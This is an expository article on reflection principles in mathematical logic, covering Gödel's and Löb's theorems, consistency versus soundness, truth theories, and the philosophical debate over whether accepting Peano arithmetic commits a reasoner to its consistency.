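# Reflection principles and self-extension: whether a formal agent can come to trust its own rules

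## Formal systems, soundness, consistency and the theorems of Gödel and Löb

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle is a statement that whatever a given formal system proves is true. Anyone who trusts a system's axioms and rules seems entitled to accept this statement and its weaker consequence, that the system never proves a contradiction. But Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. A reasoner who wants to use the statement "my rules prove only truths" therefore has to add it as a new axiom, and the enlarged system, if consistent, still cannot prove the corresponding statement about itself.

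Logicians first saw these results as an obstacle to David Hilbert's programme of the 1920s, which aimed to prove the consistency of strong mathematics by elementary means. The results also create a problem for the theory of artificial agents. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only on sentences it has verified. The machine cannot act on a sentence merely because it learns that an assistant with the same rules has proved it.

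### Peano arithmetic and three ways of standing to it

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and inference rules. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier formulas by a rule. A machine can check a proof without using the meanings of the formulas.

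The standard example is Peano arithmetic, PA. Its language has symbols for zero, for the next number (so that 0′′′ stands for 3), for addition and multiplication, and for the usual logical notions, including "for all numbers" (∀) and "there is a number" (∃). A few axioms fix how the symbols behave, for instance x + 0 = x. The others are instances of induction. For every formula φ(x) there is an axiom

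φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x),

which means that a property which holds of 0, and which passes from each number to the next, holds of all numbers. This makes infinitely many axioms, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, it is a routine mechanical task to check whether a given sentence is one of them. Finding out whether a sentence is a theorem is harder. A machine that runs through all proofs will reach a proof of the sentence if there is one, but no procedure reports in every case that there is none.

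A computer can follow the rules of PA and print its theorems without asserting them. A mathematician who accepts PA also asserts the theorems she derives. Asserting that every theorem of PA is true goes further, because that claim covers theorems whose proofs nobody has written down yet. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If she holds that PA proves only truths, she can assert, without a proof of the conjecture, that if PA proves it, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Philosophers dispute whether accepting PA already commits her to the truth of all its theorems, a question that gives *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) its title. Löb's theorem concerns the narrower question of whether PA can prove the conditional about Goldbach's conjecture.

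### Provability as a property of numbers

The language of PA refers to numbers and nothing else, so a claim about proofs needs a translation before PA can prove or refute it. Gödel's device was to assign a code number to every formula and to every finite list of formulas, in such a way that a machine can compute the number from the formula and the formula from the number. The details of the code do not matter. The relation "x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers that a machine can decide, and there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that tracks it. Where the number n codes a proof of φ, PA proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝), with ⌜φ⌝ as the numeral for the code of φ. Where n does not code such a proof, PA proves the negation. Putting "there is an x" in front gives the sentence

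□φ, short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝),

which one reads as "φ is provable". A subscript, as in □_T φ, names the theory where more than one is in play.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that this notation is slightly misleading. □φ contains only a numeral, not the sentence φ itself, and is an enormous statement about sums and products. It also differs from T ⊢ φ, which is the claim, made from outside T, that T has a proof of φ. Because □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, it can serve as an assumption or as part of a longer sentence within a proof. In the ordinary natural numbers, □_T φ is true exactly when T ⊢ φ.

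Three facts about □ carry the rest of the theory. Hilbert and Paul Bernays published a first version of them in 1939 and Löb gave them their present form. For any theory T that contains PA:

- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ is a concrete object that T can prove correct by calculation. D2 rests on the fact that a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then ψ as a last line, is a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem of T. Verifying D3 for PA takes about a dozen pages of what *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls tedious tinkering. The list does not include □φ → φ.

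### Consistency and the two reflection principles

A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything and PA refutes 0=1, it is enough to require that T does not prove 0=1. The consistency sentence Con(T) is therefore ¬□(0=1), which means "no number codes a T-proof of 0=1".

Soundness asks for more. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and for sentences of arithmetic this means true of the ordinary natural numbers. It would be convenient to have a single arithmetical sentence for this, "every provable sentence is true", but Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth stands in the way: no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences of arithmetic. Logicians use a schema instead, an infinite family of sentences with a common form. Local reflection, Rfn(T), consists of the sentences

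□φ → φ, one for each sentence φ.

Uniform reflection, RFN(T), allows φ to contain a variable and consists of the sentences

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x),

where □φ(x) means that T proves the particular sentence which results from putting the numeral for x into φ.

Local reflection yields consistency in three lines:

1. □(0=1) → 0=1, the instance of Rfn(T) for φ = "0=1".
2. ¬(0=1), a theorem of PA.
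3. ¬□(0=1), from 1 and 2. This is Con(T).

In the other direction, Con(T) yields only the part of Rfn(T) that covers universal sentences, those of the form "every number has property P" where a machine can check P for any given number. If T proves such a sentence and the sentence is false, then some number is a counterexample, and T can verify this by calculation. T then also proves the sentence's negation, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves no false universal sentences. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* records that over a weak base theory, Con(T) is equivalent to reflection for such sentences. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so PA together with Con(PA) proves that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

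For other sentences, such as ¬Con(T), consistency is not enough. The corresponding instance of local reflection is □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Its contrapositive is that if T is consistent, then T does not refute Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. With local reflection, one can therefore prove the consistency of T + Con(T). By Gödel's theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove this itself if it is consistent.

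Every instance of local reflection is also an instance of uniform reflection with an unused variable. RFN(T) adds generality over numbers. Local reflection provides one conditional for φ(0), another for φ(1), and so on, and a finite proof can use only finitely many of them, whereas uniform reflection puts them all into one sentence. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes the uniform version as the better behaved of the two. One sign of this is that uniform reflection for a class of formulas extends to those formulas with a further "for all" in front, a fact used in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019). If T proves ∀y ψ(y), it proves ψ(n) for every n, and uniform reflection for ψ then gives the truth of every case in one step.

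### Gödel's second theorem

Let T be a theory that contains PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem uses the diagonal lemma, a general method for building self-referential sentences. Given any formula A(x) with one variable, the lemma provides a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). D is usually described as ascribing the property A to itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma guarantees only that the two sides provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Applied to "x is not provable", the lemma produces a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and also ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough for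 T to carry out, so T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G. Since T proves that ¬□G is equivalent to G, a proof of Con(T) in T would give a proof of G in T, which a consistent T does not have.

Gödel's second theorem depends on how one expresses provability. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant in which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, this variant picks out the same sentences as □, yet T proves "0=1 is not provable" when "provable" has Rosser's meaning. Gödel's argument does not apply because the variant does not satisfy all of the derivability conditions. Logicians therefore say the second theorem concerns how a theory's proofs are represented within it, and not merely which sentences have proofs.

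### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability (T ⊢ H ↔ □H), whereas Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. The answer is not obvious, and neither is whether H is true. Löb derived his answer from a more general result, which he credited to his paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Its proof resembles a paradox of Haskell Curry's. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then, by what S means, if S is true, Santa Claus exists, so he exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Ordinary arithmetic escapes the paradox because it cannot express "is true". Replacing "is true" with "is provable", which arithmetic can express, turns Curry's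 argument into a correct proof of Löb's theorem.

Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence L for which line 1 holds.

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), from the left-to-right half of 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from 4 and 5.
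7. T ⊢ □φ → φ, the assumption.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ L, from 8 and the right-to-left half of 1.
10. T ⊢ □L, from 9 by D1.
11. T ⊢ φ, from 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for every sentence φ. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, where it turns "if L is provable then φ is provable" into "if L is provable then φ". This conditional is L, so T proves L, and the remaining lines follow immediately.

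Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since T ⊢ □H → H, the theorem gives T ⊢ H, and H is both provable and true. Gödel's second theorem also follows, by taking φ to be 0=1. Given ¬(0=1), Con(T) is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1. If T proved Con(T), it would prove that conditional, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0=1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T). Nor can a consistent T prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so ¬□φ implies Con(T) for any φ, and a proof of ¬□φ would give a proof of Con(T).

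The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves every conditional that ends in φ. Together, the two directions show that T proves the instance of local reflection for φ exactly when it proves φ itself, so the instances it can prove are useless. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture. Yet *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (Nogina, 2014) notes that every instance of local reflection for PA holds in the ordinary natural numbers, though PA does not prove them all.

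The obstacle is the "there is" in □φ, which means "there is a proof of φ in PA". For any particular, fully written-out list of formulas t, PA proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ". If t is a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If t is not a proof of φ, PA proves by calculation that it is not, and the conditional again follows. Logicians call this explicit reflection. When the proof is unspecified, the conditional becomes □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only if it proves φ.

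### A consistent theory with false theorems

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory, U. If U proved 0=1, PA alone would prove that ¬Con(PA) implies 0=1, and so would prove Con(PA), contradicting Gödel's theorem. But U is unsound, because its extra axiom is false.

U proves the false sentence that some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1. For each particular number n, U also proves, by direct calculation, that n does not code such a proof. No finite collection of these theorems is contradictory. U is consistent but not 1-consistent; a theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that ...", where a machine can check the condition for each number. U has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. Such a model contains the ordinary numbers followed by extra "non-standard"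 elements, and one of these satisfies the formula for "codes a PA-proof of 0=1" although it corresponds to no finite list of formulas.

U proves everything that PA proves, so U also proves that U itself is inconsistent, which is false. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves the false sentence that it is consistent, because it proves every sentence in its language.

| Theory (on the assumption that PA is sound) | Consistent | Sound | What it proves about its own consistency |
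|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | nothing either way |
| PA + Con(PA) | yes | yes | nothing either way |
| U = PA + ¬Con(PA) | yes | no | that it is inconsistent |
| PA + "0=1" | no | no | both that it is consistent and that it is not |

The only theory in the table that proves its own consistency is the inconsistent one. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to believe the theory consistent, because a faulty theory could produce the same proof. On this reading, Gödel's theorem matters mainly for what it implies about other theories. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove set theory consistent either, and Hilbert had hoped for a proof in a much weaker theory.

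PA's consistency can still be proved, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to doubt it. The theorem concerns derivations inside T, and for many theories there are convincing arguments for consistency that use principles from outside the theory. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936. It uses induction beyond the finite numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀, and Gödel's theorem implies that PA cannot prove this induction principle.

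### Reflection as a rule and reflection as an axiom

A reasoner can formalize its trust in T in two ways that look alike. It can adopt a rule of inference that lets it infer φ from a proof of □φ, or it can adopt the axiom schema Rfn(T), □φ → φ.

The rule adds no theorems to a sound theory. If T proves □φ and T is sound, then □φ is true, so T already has a proof of φ. At most the rule saves work, since, as Weaver points out, a proof of φ may be astronomically long while the proof that it exists is short. The argument requires only 1-consistency, which is weaker than soundness, because □φ is a "there is a number" sentence. Consistency alone is not enough. The theory U is consistent but proves □(0=1), where □ stands for provability in U, so adding the rule would let U prove 0=1 and make it inconsistent.

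The axiom, by contrast, adds a great deal. By Löb's theorem, its instance for any sentence that T does not prove is itself unprovable in T. The axiom is stronger because it can be used under a supposition or in one branch of a proof by cases, whereas the rule applies only once □φ is a theorem. For example, T proves the sentence "Con(T), or else T proves Con(T)", because an inconsistent T proves everything. With the axiom, Con(T) follows by cases, since it either holds already or is provable and therefore holds. The rule does not help here, because a sound T proves neither alternative on its own.

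Weaver gives a more philosophical reason to separate the two forms. He treats provability informally, as the existence of a perfect rational justification. Someone who has proved that A is provable in this sense should be able to infer A. But accepting the general conditional "if A is provable, then A" is circular, because it means accepting the conclusion of every proof, including any that use the conditional itself as a premise.

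The circle has a precise counterpart in formal theories. Adding Rfn(T) to a sound theory T is safe, since the new axioms are true, but the box in them still refers to provability in T, not in the enlarged theory. The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory V whose axioms include □_V φ → φ for every φ, with the box referring to provability in V itself. But V then proves every instance of its own local reflection, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, including 0=1. A consistent extension by reflection can therefore prove the reflection principle for the theory it extends, but not for itself. The theory T+1, which is T with RFN(T) as additional axioms, proves Con(T) and much else, but if it is consistent it does not prove Con(T+1).

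### Each proof and all proofs

With a variable in the formula, even the rule form stops being innocent. Let A(g) be the formula "g does not code a T-proof of 0=1". For every theory T that contains PA, T proves

∀g □A(g),

that is, "for each g, T proves that g does not code a proof of 0=1". Weaver sets out the argument. Take any g. Either g does not code a proof of 0=1, and then a finite calculation shows this and T can reproduce the calculation, or g does code one. In that case T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). Either way T proves A(g). All of this reasoning goes through inside T.

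The sentence ∀g A(g), however, is Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove. So T proves that it can prove every case, but it does not prove the general statement. A rule that allowed the step from a proof of ∀x □φ(x) to ∀x φ(x) would let T prove Con(T), so no consistent theory that contains PA can be closed under such a rule. Uniform reflection for T allows this step in the stronger theory T+1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses the same formula to show that "for all x, it is provable that A(x)" does not imply "it is provable that for all x, A(x)", although PA proves the converse implication for every formula.

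The non-standard models help explain the failure. A model of U contains an extra element c that satisfies the formula for being the code of a proof of 0=1. The general statement ∀g A(g) is false in this model, with c as the counterexample. But ∀g □A(g) is true there, even for c, because in a model where 0=1 has a "proof" every sentence has one. PA's axioms hold in this model, so everything PA proves must hold in it too, and PA therefore cannot prove ∀g A(g).

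Sergei Artemov draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that Hilbert understood consistency as a series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D does not end in a contradiction. PA proves every member of this series, so adding them all as axioms would not strengthen it. The single sentence Con(PA) is strictly stronger, because its quantifier also covers the non-standard elements of non-standard models. On Artemov's account, one proves a series by giving an operation that produces a proof of each member, together with a proof that the operation always works. He calls this pair a selector proof. His selector for PA relies on the classical fact that, for every n, PA proves the consistency of the fragment with only its first n axioms. Any derivation D uses finitely many axioms, so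 it lies in one of these fragments, and PA proves that D does not end in 0=1. PA also proves that this method works for every D. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that PA proves its own consistency in Hilbert's sense, and that the mathematics of Gödel's theorem is correct but the philosophical reading of it was mistaken.

The two-case argument for ∀g □A(g) also yields an explicit operation, which checks whether a given g codes a proof of 0=1. If it does not, the operation writes out the calculation showing this; if it does, the operation extends that proof to a proof of A(g). This works for every theory that contains PA, including inconsistent theories and U, which proves itself inconsistent. The formal half of a selector proof is therefore no evidence that a theory is consistent or sound. In reply to a closely related objection, Artemov says that formalization only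 checks that no outside assumptions have slipped in, while the conviction comes from the informal mathematical proof, which would fail for an inconsistent theory. That is reasonable, but it bases trust on the informal argument and not on the theorem that PA derives. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, examines the method more generally and finds both a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme and infinitely many sound theories, each properly stronger than PA, whose consistency PA can prove in the selector sense.

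The dispute over which statement deserves the name "consistency" does not change the arithmetic facts for a reasoner who wants to extend its rules. PA does not prove ∀g A(g), and PA + Con(PA) has theorems that PA lacks.

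## A reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic: is it committed to consistency?

Suppose a mathematician accepts PA without reservation. She believes its axioms, reasons by classical logic and believes whatever she proves. PA does not prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so any reason she has to accept that statement must come from outside PA.

The philosophical debate depends on the difference between justification, entitlement and commitment. A reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) has a justification for Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, if she has evidence or an argument that supports it. She has an entitlement to Con(PA) if she may rely on it without evidence. She has a commitment to it if she cannot rationally keep accepting PA while refusing to accept Con(PA). This commitment is not evidence for Con(PA), because she could also meet it by giving up PA.

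### The soundness argument

The usual argument for Con(PA) goes by way of truth:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. Each inference rule leads from true sentences only to true sentences.
3. Therefore every sentence that PA proves is true, by induction on the number of lines in its proof.
4. The sentence 0=1 is not true.
5. Therefore PA does not prove 0=1.

PA cannot reproduce line 3. The induction needs a formula expressing "every sentence with a proof of at most n lines is true", and by Tarski's theorem, arithmetic has no such formula. Line 1 has the same problem, because PA's induction axioms can be arbitrarily complex.

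For each k, some arithmetical formula defines truth for the sentences of PA with at most k alternations between "for all" and "there is", but no single formula works for every k. Using these partial definitions, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, and Artemov's selector proof relies on this fact.

### What a truth predicate adds

The obvious remedy is to add the missing word. One extends the language with a new symbol T, read as "is true", and lays down how the truth of an arithmetical sentence depends on its parts:

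- An equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true.
- ∀x φ(x) is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n.

Logicians call PA with these axioms CT⁻, for "compositional truth". CT⁻ is a conservative extension of PA, meaning it proves no sentence in the language of arithmetic that PA does not already prove. It therefore does not prove Con(PA), because it has induction only for formulas that don't contain T. CT⁻ does prove that if φ and φ → ψ are true, then so is ψ. But concluding that proofs of every length end in a truth requires induction on a formula that contains T.

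The theory CT has the same truth axioms but also allows T in the induction axioms. CT can then prove line 1 for all of PA's induction axioms with a single argument. For any arithmetical formula φ(x), the property "φ(n) is true" is expressible with T, and induction for this property shows that the induction axiom for φ is true. Line 3 becomes an ordinary induction, and its conclusion is the single sentence "every sentence that PA proves is true", which logicians call global reflection. For any particular formula φ, CT also proves that φ(n) is true exactly when φ(n) holds. Uniform reflection for PA follows, and with it Con(PA).

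So the arithmetical strength comes from the wider induction, not from the truth axioms alone. Whether our mathematician should accept the wider induction depends on why she accepts induction at all. If she thinks induction holds for every property of numbers she understands, she has no reason to exclude "φ(n) is true". If she accepts only the instances in the language of PA, she can understand T and still decline to extend induction to formulas that contain it.

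If the reasoner accepts a theory of truth that, together with PA, implies reflection, then reflection is an explicit consequence of what she accepts rather than an implicit commitment, as Brauer (2022) points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*. Her reason for believing the theory of truth then needs examining. De Coster (2021), in *Axiomatic truth theories and reflection principles*, describes a related dispute about deflationism, the view that truth has only a minor linguistic role. Critics object that a truth theory cannot both be conservative and support ordinary reasoning about truth. One recent reply is that the extra strength needed for this reasoning comes from an implicit commitment to reflection.

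It is also unclear whether the soundness argument could ever give anyone new justification for believing that PA is consistent. An argument fails to transmit justification if a person needs justification for its conclusion before she can have any for its premises. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, notes that hardly anyone disputes the validity of soundness arguments, but their epistemic value is in doubt. Whether the soundness argument fails in this way depends on one's general view of justification. On a "conservative" view, a person needs some assurance that PA is consistent before she can justifiably hold its axioms true, so the argument gives her nothing new. On a "liberal" view, she needs only to lack reasons for doubt, and then the argument can support its conclusion. Even so, it is unlikely to persuade someone seriously undecided about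 the consistency of PA, since that person is also undecided about line 1.

The argument still has some value. Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that logicians have made bad mistakes in formulating systems of rules. Checking line 2 rule by rule can expose such a mistake, because it tests whether the written rules are the ones the mathematician meant to accept.

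### The implicit commitment thesis

Many logicians think that a reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic is committed to its consistency, even without a theory of truth. It seems odd, if not incoherent, to believe the axioms but refuse to say that they are consistent. The best-known version of this view is Solomon Feferman's. In 1962 he wrote that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the system it is added to. In 1988 he described reflection as a way to find out what is implicit in accepting a system, by which he meant what one ought to accept "on the same fundamental grounds".

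The implicit commitment thesis is that anyone who accepts a mathematical theory S is thereby committed to further statements that S does not prove, such as Con(S) or the reflection principles for S. Its defenders disagree about what "committed" means. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) rejects Feferman's claim that a person who accepts S is rationally required to accept reflection for S on the same grounds. A weaker claim is that a person who knows S and nothing more can come to know reflection principles for S without justifying them. Horsten defends this claim, but only for consistency.

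### Łełyk and Nicolai's derivation

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai tried to derive the thesis from simpler assumptions. They write 𝓘(τ) for the implicit commitments of a theory τ and require only that 𝓘 obey two principles. Both principles refer to a weak system of arithmetic, which they use as a neutral standard for facts about axioms and proofs.

- **Invariance.** Suppose a fast procedure turns every proof in τ into a proof of the same sentence in σ, and the weak system can prove this. Then everything in 𝓘(τ) is also in 𝓘(σ).
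- **Reflection.** Suppose the weak system proves that all the sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... are axioms of τ. Then ∀x φ(x) is in 𝓘(τ).

The first principle is meant to express the idea that a person's commitments do not depend on how she lists her axioms. Under the second, someone who has accepted every instance of a generalisation as an axiom can hardly reject the generalisation.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* sketches the proof that these principles place the whole of RFN(τ) in 𝓘(τ), for any theory τ in the language of arithmetic that contains the weak system. Fix a formula φ(y). Let τ′ be the theory whose axioms are those of τ together with, for all numbers m and n, the sentence

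"if m codes a τ-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".

1. τ already proves each of the new axioms, by explicit reflection.
2. The weak system can verify this and can supply the proofs by a fast procedure. So invariance applies, and everything in 𝓘(τ′) is in 𝓘(τ).
3. The weak system also proves that the new sentences are axioms of τ′ for all m and n, because that is how τ′ was defined.
4. By the reflection principle, 𝓘(τ′) contains the generalisation "for all m and n, if m codes a τ-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".
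5. This is the same as ∀n (□_τ φ(n) → φ(n)), the instance of RFN(τ) for φ.
6. By step 2 this instance is in 𝓘(τ). Since φ was arbitrary, 𝓘(τ) contains all of RFN(τ).

Substituting 0=1 for φ in the generalisation gives Con(τ). If 𝓘(τ) is exactly what τ + RFN(τ) proves, both principles hold, so they do not require 𝓘(τ) to include anything stronger.

A doubter has to reject one of the two principles, but it is not obvious which, because each is harmless alone. If 𝓘(τ) is just τ, invariance holds without any new commitments. The reflection principle by itself adds nothing to a theory such as PA, whose axioms come from finitely many ordinary schemas. The added strength comes only from applying the reflection principle to τ′ and then using invariance to carry the result back to τ.

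Together, the principles remove the difference between axioms and theorems. Suppose τ demonstrably proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, by proofs that a fast procedure can supply. One may then relabel these theorems as axioms, generalise, and return to τ. This is a version of the step from "each case is provable" to "all cases hold", which no consistent theory containing PA can take about itself. Halbach notes, following Feferman, that over PA this step is equivalent to uniform reflection. The derivation is therefore not circular, but anyone who doubts RFN(PA) has the same reason to doubt the combined principles.

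Invariance seems the better assumption to reject. Rejecting it means saying that two equivalent lists of axioms can commit their users to different things. Someone who accepts all the sentences of a family as axioms usually does so because she sees them as instances of one general truth. Someone who accepts PA and finds that it proves each axiom of PA′ has reached them by a calculation that varies from case to case, and in some cases would go through a contradiction if there were one. She need not have the general truth in mind. Rejecting invariance has a drawback, since it makes commitment depend on how a theory is axiomatised, but others in this debate accept something similar. Brauer, who defends implicit commitment, insists that a person accepts a theory only under a particular description of its axioms, and may be able to justify one axiomatisation and not another.

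The theorem also applies to the unsound theory U, which is PA + ¬Con(PA). The two principles commit anyone who accepts U to Con(U), although U proves that U is inconsistent, so that person's commitments contradict one another. That may be the right verdict on someone who accepts U, but it confirms that deriving a commitment to a statement is not a reason to believe the statement. Our mathematician can conclude from the derivation for PA only that she should either accept Con(PA) or reconsider PA.

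### Reasoners who stop at their axioms

Walter Dean objected in 2014 that some coherent positions in the philosophy of mathematics rule out the extra commitment. He calls these positions epistemically stable. *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough 2024) defines the term to mean that there is a coherent rationale for accepting the axioms, and that this rationale does not oblige anyone to accept statements that don't follow logically from them. Dean's two examples are finitism and Isaacson's thesis.

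Finitists refuse to treat the natural numbers as a completed infinite totality. William Tait argued in 1981 that the functions they can accept are exactly the primitive recursive ones, which are built from simple functions by fixed rules for passing from each number to the next. The theorems they can accept are those of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA. If Tait is right, a finitist has grounds for accepting every theorem of PRA but not for accepting Con(PRA).

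Daniel Isaacson makes a comparable claim for PA. He holds that PA contains exactly those truths that one can perceive from a grasp of the structure of the natural numbers, or derive from other such truths. Gödel's sentence for PA is a truth about numbers, but nobody sees that it is true by thinking about numbers alone. One also has to recognise that the sentence concerns provability in PA and that PA is consistent. Isaacson calls the concepts involved "hidden" higher-order concepts. On this view, a mathematician whose only ground for PA is her grasp of the number structure could accept PA and decline Con(PA) without making a mistake.

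Brauer answers the two cases differently. Tait himself says that the finitist cannot recognise PRA as a whole, because that requires the general notion of a function, which finitists lack. She can accept each axiom when she meets it, but she does not accept all of PRA under any description. Brauer's thesis concerns people who accept a theory under a description, so it does not apply to her. This is a good reply about finitism, but it does not help against Isaacson, whose mathematician can survey the axioms of PA.

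Brauer concedes part of the point about Isaacson. He grants that an intelligent animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason with them without having the general concept of a proof, and that such an animal would not be committed to reflection. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept, as people do or can. But the concession may not go far enough, because the concept of proof lets a mathematician understand Con(PA), while Dean asked what warrants it. A follower of Isaacson can understand the sentence and still say that her reasons for PA do not extend to it.

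Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, accept more of Dean's argument. They divide implicit commitment into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part is a "semantic core" that everyone who accepts S must also accept, and it includes the statement that the axioms of S are true. The variable part depends on their justification for S, which determines whether they must also accept reflection principles. The core is a compositional theory of truth, and as Brauer notes, it is conservative, so Dean's stable reasoners can accept it and remain stable. This agrees with the difference between CT⁻ and CT, since the mathematician can accept that the axioms are true and still lack the induction needed to prove that all theorems are true. On this account, her colleague's question has no general answer, because the answer depends on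 why she believes PA.

A reasoner's commitments also depend on how it accepts the theory. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki argue that even people who use a theory as a tool take on some non-trivial commitments, though weaker ones than people who accept it as a foundation.

### Entitlement, certainty and believability

Horsten agrees with Dean that a person cannot be blamed for accepting PA and nothing more, but he denies that she has to stop there. His argument uses Crispin Wright's notion of a cognitive project, a question together with a method for answering it. According to Wright, a person is entitled to rely on a presupposition of her project if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright's main example is the existence of an external world,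 which every ordinary use of the senses presupposes.

For Horsten, proving things in PA is such a project, and Con(PA) is one of its presuppositions. The mathematician relies on it before she has thought about it. Horsten then describes how she can turn this reliance into a belief. First she notices that she accepts every instance of the induction schema and every logical axiom and rule, and she concludes that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves. Next she realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to the project would collapse. She can then rationally either revise her commitment to PA or form the belief that PA is consistent. If she has no reason to revise, she may form the belief. Horsten holds that this belief can amount to knowledge even though she has no justification for it.

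Halbach calls this a sleight of hand and says he would not accept it in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof. The complaint is partly unfair, since Horsten does not claim to have a proof. But the first stage has a difficulty. To conclude that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves, Horsten's mathematician uses mathematical induction in a language that extends the language of arithmetic. This is the same kind of step that separates CT from CT⁻, with "I am disposed to believe" in place of "is true". Someone who declined to extend induction to the truth predicate T could also decline to extend it here.

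Entitlement handles the theory U better than the two principles for 𝓘 do. A person who works in U can prove that U is inconsistent, so she has strong reason to think the presupposition false. Wright's first condition therefore fails, and she has no entitlement to Con(U). For PA, the first condition holds as far as anyone knows. Martin Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai have combined Wright's notion with a truth predicate for which "φ" and "φ is true" are always interchangeable. Their approach requires a non-classical logic, because in classical logic full interchangeability leads to the liar paradox.

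Brauer wants more than entitlement. He calls a statement mathematically certain for someone if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and argues that certainty about axioms extends to local reflection. It is certain that if φ is provable from the axioms and the axioms hold, then φ holds. The axioms are certain. So it is certain that if φ is provable from them, φ holds. If this is right, a mathematician who is certain of PA has a full justification for Con(PA), as strong as her justification for PA itself.

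The argument is attractive, but its first premise is that logic is sound for proofs of any length, which CT could prove only with the wider induction. Brauer replies that he needs no theory of truth, because the mathematician only has to be responsive to her reasons and need not be able to state them. He also limits the argument to certainty, for a reason an anonymous referee gave him. Suppose ordinary justification worked the same way, so that anyone with a justification for some axioms also had one for whatever follows from them. An inconsistent theory implies 0=1, which nobody can justifiably believe, so nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. Yet Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his system of logic before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in it in 1902. Brauer's argument therefore doesn't apply to a mathematician who is well justified in believing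 PA but not certain of it.

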